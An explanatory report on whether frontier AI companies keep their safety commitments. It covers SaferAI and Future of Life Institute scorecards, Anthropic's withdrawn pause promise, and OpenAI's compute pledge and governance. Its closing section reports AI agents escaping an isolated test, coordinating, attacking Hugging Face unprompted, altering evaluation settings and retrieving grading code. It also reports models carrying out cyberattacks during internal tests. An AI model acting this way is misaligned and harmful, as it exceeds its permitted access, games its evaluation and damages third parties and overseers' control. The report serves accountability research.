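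British politicians have continued to ask for stronger checks. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release among the gaps in British policy. Companies are still making voluntary promises. In December 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had agreed to ten principles for responsible development.

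### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

In their study at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues weighted 65 criteria by importance and judged each company on each criterion, making 780 judgements in total. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and others, which drew on finance as well as aviation and nuclear power.

One criterion asks whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every type of risk. A risk tolerance is the most risk the company is willing to accept. For biological weapons it could be a number of deaths, for cyberattacks an amount of economic damage, and for either it could be a description of a scenario. Scorers could give 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. These invented examples show roughly how the scale would apply:

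| What a framework contains | Probable score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how much risk the company accepts | 0% |
| A promise to keep risks "acceptable", with no explanation | 10% |
| A scenario the company would not accept for biological weapons, but nothing for cyberattacks | 25% or 50% |
| A clear limit for every type of risk, with reasons | 90% or 100% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Outsiders who don't know how much risk a company accepts can't tell whether its thresholds are strict enough, or notice if it later accepts more.

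Stelling and colleagues grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas. Anthropic scored 26% on identifying risks, 21% on analysing them, 41% on treating them and 49% on governance, or 34% overall. The other overall scores were 33% for OpenAI, 24% for G42, 21% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind, 18% each for Amazon and Microsoft, 16% each for Nvidia and xAI, 11% for Magic, 10% for Naver and 8% for Cohere. The median was 18%. In an earlier round that TIME reported in July 2025, Anthropic scored 35%.

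They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best provision any company had written for each criterion. Suppose one company scores 75% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 10% and 50%. Their averages are 42.5% and 30%, but the ceiling is 62.5%. For the real frameworks it was 51%:

| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
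| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The gap in governance is hard to excuse, because companies do not need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or involve internal auditors. Yet only Anthropic documented a role similar to an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, by contrast, combining every company's best provisions adds almost nothing to OpenAI's score, so the companies have little to learn from one another. Part of the problem may be that nobody yet knows how to do this analysis well.

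The peer ceiling is probably somewhat too high because scoring involves judgement, and taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also selects the scorers' most generous mistakes. Promises are also easier to copy than to carry out, and a company could reach 51% by editing a document without running any extra tests.

The scoring process had other weaknesses. One researcher initially scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two others reviewed all the scores. This is less independent than having two people score everything separately, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. Stelling and colleagues partly make up for this by publishing their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so a company can identify the exact judgement it disputes. They also disclose a conflict of interest: SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which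 came third. G42's high score could equally mean that it took good advice.

SaferAI's first round, in October 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, including model cards and research, while the latest covers only the frameworks. That change alone could lower a company's score, so the declines TIME reported for Anthropic and Google DeepMind since the first round should be interpreted with care.

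The low median of 18% is evidence that AI companies' written promises are vague and incomplete, but it does not measure how far they lag behind airlines or nuclear operators. Stelling and colleagues used those industries' principles as an ideal, but they did not score any airline or reactor operator against the same 65 criteria. They call the benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

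### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index comes somewhat closer to measuring what companies do. Its Summer 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June and grouped its 37 indicators into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The risk assessment section covers the tests that companies ran on their flagship models, not those they promised.

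The seven reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. The institute converted the letters to numbers (a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0), averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, and averaged the six areas. The overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The scores can be compared with those in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition and the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition:

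| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not covered | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
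| Mistral | not covered | not covered | 0.33 | F |

Small changes in these scores mean very little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. A single reviewer could account for that drop. If five reviewers grade an area and one of them lowers a company from B to C, the area's average falls by 0.2 and the overall score falls by 0.03.

xAI's fall of 0.52 since December is more likely to reflect something real. The reviewers criticised it for reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. DeepSeek's score more than doubled and then more than halved within a year, which is harder to explain. The panel changed from six reviewers to eight and then seven, and the latest edition added indicators on military use and on major incidents, so some of the swing may come from the index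 itself.

The index reports several facts about testing that do not appear in the frameworks. None of the companies had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares how well people complete a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. The Seoul companies promised to assess risks before deployment, but the commitments do not define deployment, so OpenAI can argue that internal use doesn't count, much as Google argued that an experimental release didn't.

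### The weakest area

Companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, D+. Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies failed. (The index's written summary gives the best grade as C-, but its table of grades shows D+.) In December 2025, these three companies had each received a D and all the others had failed.

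The reviewers found that even the leading developers had "no explicit safety strategy", and credited them mainly for their safety research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, arguing that detecting a dangerous model is not the same as preventing one.

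These grades do not measure broken promises, because no company promised in Seoul to work out how to control AI more capable than people. Researchers do not agree on how to do it, and the standard is very demanding. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes the reviewer Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asking for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. The grades are more damaging to companies whose leaders warn of extinction, because these companies are building the technology without a plan the reviewers find credible.

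### Whether the index is fair

The institute is not a neutral observer. Axios noted that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

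If all ten indicators counted equally, those two would make up about 3% of the overall grade. Full marks on both would add at most 0.14 to Mistral's score, which would still be failing. The reviewers' general outlook probably affects the grades more, since a less worried panel might have graded every company higher. But that panel would have had to disagree with this one about a great deal to put Mistral ahead of Anthropic, so the ranking of the companies is more reliable than their letter grades.

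SaferAI also puts Anthropic and OpenAI first, but this is only weak confirmation. The institute's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected, so the two assessments share some strengths and mistakes.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral releases its model weights, so businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine them. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk. The complaint about open models has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and preventing this is much harder once anyone can download the weights.

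But Mistral received an F in five of the six areas, including governance, whose indicators include whistleblower protection and legal structure. A company can publish a whistleblowing policy whether or not it publishes its model weights. Meta has also released model weights, and it has a safety framework. In June 2026, sixteen months after the Paris deadline, Mistral still had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

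## Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a safety framework, eight months before the Seoul summit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the September 2023 original "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. In practice this was a promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Less than nine months later, the company disclosed in a stock market filing that it had reached the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

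### How the promise worked

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic described both in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place before going further.

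ASL-3 had two parts, one against misuse and one against theft of the model weights. In October 2024, Anthropic published its plan for the first part, which had four layers. Access controls would give different users different permissions. Smaller AI models called classifiers would check prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring would look for anything the classifiers had missed. If someone found a way to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, known as a jailbreak, a response team would fix the weakness.

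The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund, writing for the AI policy think tank GovAI, trace it to a clause about an "extreme emergency". In 2023, the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, a condition that an ordinary competitor could meet through carelessness. Anthropic would also have to make the case to the American government for regulating the risk.

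Anthropic also reported where it had fallen short in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had not designed the tests in one area to show the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up of a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A three-day delay is trivial, and a company that admits to one is probably tracking its own compliance. But Anthropic responded to the lapses by changing its rules, extending the testing interval from three months to six and replacing the sixfold margin with an informal estimate. In March 2025, it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

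### The switch to ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards because it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. This is good evidence of follow-through, because the company could have used the same uncertainty to justify waiting. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers, and that it met the standard at "reasonable costs". It has not published a figure, so outsiders cannot tell how large a sacrifice this was.

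Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet that same month. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May, did not require ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders or by insiders working under pressure from a state. The previous version had made an exception only for insiders who were both highly sophisticated and under state pressure.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasoning for the change. The main biological danger was that many people would gain access to an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, although a stolen model could also reach many people if the thief published it. The timing is harder to defend because outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have met the earlier wording.

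### What version 3.0 changed

By early 2026, Anthropic was approaching another threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for such models. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its safety policy.

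The new version changed several other commitments:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No general commitment; delays only in certain competitive situations |
| Security against state-level thieves | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Levels set out two steps beyond current capabilities | Plans for the next step only |
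| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Among the listed risks | Not listed |
| ASL-3 protections | In force | Still in force, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
| Compliance officer and confidential reporting by staff | Required | Still required |

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would wait until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

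Neither promise applies if several companies are in a close race and one of them is careless, because the close race rules out the first promise and the careless company rules out the second. Yet competition puts the most pressure on safety in this situation. Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point: Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if others fell short, whereas now it begins with weaker ones and tightens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

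In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report would cover its public models and any internal ones that posed significantly greater risks, and explain why Anthropic thought the benefits justified going ahead. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments". An outside reviewer has to examine a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions.

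### Whether Anthropic was right to drop it

Anthropic mainly argues, as in the two-company example, that a company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage. It adds that the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also expected that one company could not achieve some of the later safeguards by itself. RAND, an American research institute, has concluded that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have formally kept the promise by defining ASL-4 so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the promise's purpose.

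Anthropic also cited the incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. That is a flaw, but Anthropic could have addressed it by letting an outside body make that decision instead of removing the pause.

Part of the critics' complaint is that Anthropic and its staff dishonestly let people think the policy was binding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accuses the company of breaking promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, partly conceded the point in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself, but that it had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

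Both accounts can be true. The exception was in a footnote, while the opening summary described a commitment not to train or deploy. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it became hard to keep, and said openly that it was doing so before reaching the higher levels. It did not release a model that the policy prohibited, so in that narrow sense it did not break the promise. But for anyone who had counted on the pause as protection, withdrawing the promise had much the same effect as breaking it. The only penalty was criticism and some loss of trust.

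GovAI's verdict was mixed. Williams and Freund at first reacted badly because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They later warmed to the new version, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought the company could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the exception, or dropped the promise and explained why. They preferred the last option because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

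They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation.

### Whether the new promises were kept

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 on 24 February, so the second was due by 24 August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the second report on 14 August, ten days before the deadline. The next is due in February 2027.

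The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included disclosures that a company would not make just to look good. It covered two unreleased models, one of which staff were already using heavily. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". One reason was that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

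The report also revealed a gap in the ASL-3 safeguards. For eleven months, Anthropic had left its biological weapons classifiers off in conversations with contractors, a total of 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic downgraded its February assessment as a result. Contractors are easier to identify than members of the public, which probably limits the danger. Still, the classifiers were a central part of the safeguards that Anthropic cites as its best example of follow-through, and outsiders learned of the gap only because the company reported it.

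Anthropic has also met several of its roadmap goals. By April 2026, it had launched its planned research projects on unusually strong security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before the target date. The goal was for the system to match or beat everything that participants in Anthropic's bug bounty could find, and Anthropic tested it against bounties run between April and September. The goal was demanding and fairly specific, but Anthropic ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

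The August report received an outside review, which the policy did not require because Anthropic had not yet declared that its models had crossed the research threshold. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, twelve weeks after the report. METR saw a private version of the report and other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

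### Reaching the threshold

The threshold METR was examining is met if the pace of AI progress doubles and AI doing the research is likely to be one of the reasons. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

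Anthropic has revised this definition twice since version 3.0, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in December. Under the new wording, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this difficult to define. The change took effect one week before the date that the August report covered.

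In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July, but with a figure that close, small choices about the definition or the data could change the answer.

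On 10 November, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. The filing did not identify the future models or give the expected acceleration, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

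Under the earlier policy, reaching a threshold without the required safeguards would have forced Anthropic to pause or invoke its exception. Version 3.4 instead calls for more ambitious security research, thorough tests of the behaviour of Anthropic's models, central logs of all critical AI development and regular reports that outsiders can review. Anthropic told the SEC that it was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead probably does not apply, because the company would need clear evidence that no competitor was close.

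The announcement fits Anthropic's argument about incentives, since the company declared the threshold met once doing so no longer risked a pause. It also fits the critics' view that Anthropic removed the pause requirement shortly before it would have had to pause. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation matters more.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to help balance its public mission against its shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, which gives it far more power than a committee that can only give advice.

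Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. All are accomplished and have careers outside Anthropic, which should make it easier to disagree with management, but none is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

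The trust's access to information is fairly good and has improved. Since April 2026, the policy has required regular briefings for the trustees, let them order an outside review of a Risk Report and given them approval over the choice of reviewers. They also receive the full reports, but normally after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved them and decided what to do.

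The trust's direct power to block a decision covers only Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with other companies' models. It cannot veto changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting it. The trustees could replace directors if they objected strongly enough, but that is a drastic step and would probably come too late to stop a particular release.

Others can also overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. It described this as a safeguard for shareholders. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited the same provision as a reason to doubt that the trust had real power. Since the prospectus came out,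 Mowshowitz has concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders will also hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

The trust is not publicly known to have refused to approve a report or removed a director over safety. It passes the test on independence and mostly passes on information, but its willingness to stop anything remains unproven.

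### Similar clauses at other companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also promised to halt, but each promise contains an exception or has become looser. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, ruled out releasing a model that still posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards, or developing it further if the risk was above "high". The April 2025 version still requires safeguards at dangerous levels of capability. But it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

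Under Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, the company was to put development or release on hold, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Under the February 2025 version, its response might include a hold. The company added that its adoption of the framework could depend on whether other companies did the same.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised more bluntly to stop developing a model if the model would make a catastrophe possible and Meta could not reduce the risk. From the start, however, the promise covered only models that would "uniquely" enable the catastrophe, so Meta could continue development if a rival's model already offered the same help.

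All of these companies therefore make their caution depend partly on how cautious others are. OpenAI's exception has the clearest conditions. Meta's is arguably the easiest to use, since it doesn't require the company to announce that standards have changed.

### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies supported the call, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk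 of SpaceX, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

Amodei was not offering to restore Anthropic's old promise. "Pacing" would not mean halting training, only taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. The plan had three steps:

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees | Anthropic committed to this alone |
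| Agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments |
| Coordinate with authoritarian countries | Governments |

The second step needs government help partly because the law makes some forms of coordination between competitors difficult. Only the first step binds Anthropic regardless of what others do. That step does not slow anything down by itself, but it makes other promises easier to check. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

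That month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The Russian news outlet РБК reported in *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026) that the legislation would also impose a pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trained a new frontier model. Amodei still called stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

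Karpf accepts that competition is driving companies to take risks but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors while it was preparing to sell shares. The prospectus somewhat supports this objection. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this.

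## OpenAI's promises on safety research, board control and releases

Besides its conditional clause on halting, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give a fixed share of its computing power to safety research. It also gave a nonprofit board control over the business and promised to hold back models that fell short of its safety standards. People familiar with the research team say the team never received close to the promised computing power. The board dismissed the chief executive once, and he returned within five days. But in September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release the following month, because of how the model behaved in safety tests.

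### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that such AI could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI therefore promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

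The 20% promise was hard to check because it had no agreed method of calculation. According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years. The table shows how much the method mattered. It assumes that the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that the team lasted ten and a half months.

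| Reading of the pledge | Units due in the first year | Units due by the team's end |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | About 17 |
| 5% every year | 5 | About 4 |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 1 | About 1 |

All of Kahn's half-dozen sources said the team never received anything close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between quarterly budget rounds, but managers routinely refused this team's requests. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If both percentages refer to the same computing power, OpenAI fell short on the first two readings of its promise. On the last reading, it could still have kept the promise by hugely increasing the team's share in the fourth year, but it disbanded the team within a year.

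Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who worked with a research team may tend to think it deserved more. But Leike made the same complaint publicly, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed only about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the boardroom fight of November 2023, in which Sutskever was on the losing side, while another said it had been there from the beginning.

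The pledge's wording gives OpenAI a partial defence. OpenAI pledged the computing power to the problem of controlling superintelligence, not strictly to the team, and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. It also has until July 2027 to use it. Because the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it gets easier to keep as the company grows. If OpenAI's computing power has increased tenfold since then, the whole pledge amounts to 2% of what it has now. OpenAI may well have spent that much on alignment research already, but it did not respond to Kahn's questions, and outsiders cannot check without its accounts.

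Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Goldman (2024) reported the same day that OpenAI was dissolving the team. About 25 people moved to other work in the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They wanted more emphasis on testing the models then in development and less on theories about controlling future ones.

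OpenAI also said it was moving the researchers into its wider research arm. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building models may influence them more than a separate team could. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The reorganisation also removed the only unit whose budget anyone could have compared with the pledge.

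Former staff had a strong reason to keep quiet about all this, because OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it. After Vox reported the terms, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The threat could still have discouraged people from speaking, and without former staff the public would have known almost nothing about the computing pledge.

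### Nonprofit control and the dismissal of Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled that arm and owed its duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On paper, this was a strong safeguard, because the board could dismiss the chief executive even if every investor objected.

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), staff including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had compiled memos alleging a pattern of deception by Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board brought Altman back. The board reinstated him five days after the dismissal. Sutskever,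 who had voted to dismiss Altman, expressed deep regret, and he and several other directors gave up their seats.

Altman's dismissal was not clearly about safety. In March 2024, OpenAI summarised an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, and found that Altman's conduct had not required removal. The inquiry produced no written report, according to Tech Brew, so outsiders have only the company's summary. The board was not trying to stop a dangerous release, so the dismissal is weak evidence of whether it would have done so.

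Sam Altman's dismissal and return in 2023 show that a board's legal powers may have little effect in practice. The board had the right to choose the chief executive, but it could not run the company without the staff, who had another employer willing to hire them and held shares that would lose value if OpenAI collapsed. A board that tried to block a very profitable model might face the same resistance.

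### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which its nonprofit would give up control. It reversed that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The following month, two watchdog groups published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of legal documents, press reports and insider accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that the groups used it to question OpenAI's leadership and safety culture and to call for reforms as the company became more focused on profit.

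The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also obtained written undertakings that the directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards for a model or halt its release.

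Applying the governance test to the old board and to this committee gives mixed results:

| Question | Board in November 2023 | Safety and Security Committee since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The board chose its own members | The foundation's board, most of whose members also joined the company's board |
| What does it know? | Largely what executives told it | Largely what executives tell it about safety tests |
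| What can it block? | It could dismiss the chief executive | It can halt a release |
| Has it used that power? | Yes, but Altman returned in five days | Not publicly known |

The committee's power to delay a model is more practical than the old board's power to dismiss a popular chief executive, because a delay is a much smaller step and staff are less likely to revolt over it. The committee's power is also more direct than that of Anthropic's trust, which would usually have to replace directors to stop a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined only the foundation's board, which gives him some distance from the business.

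In ordinary cases, though, management still decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, senior leadership can accept or reject the safeguards that the Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the committee oversees those decisions. To stop leadership from overruling the group, the committee would have to learn of the decision in time and be willing to intervene. Tech Brew reports that Altman's allies now fill the board that once had the power to dismiss him. Altman told the New Yorker that he felt little affinity with much of traditional AI safety thinking, but indicated that OpenAI would keep running safety projects.

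OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements such as those of the European Union's AI Act. The framework states that it overlaps with the Preparedness Framework and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An outsider checking whether OpenAI followed its rules therefore has to establish which rules applied.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

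In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR investigated the following month, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, and they seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

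The agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quoted in November, five of them ran commands on its research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. Wang and colleagues had earlier given OpenAI a point for stating that it kept model weights in secure research environments. OpenAI has said nothing to suggest that the agents took any weights, but the incident shows that outsiders can learn little about how well a company's security works from its published description.

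It is clearer that OpenAI made a serious mistake than that it broke a promise. It was testing for dangerous cyber capabilities, as it had promised the White House. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the test could reveal their full abilities. This is a legitimate way to test a model, but it makes containment much more important.

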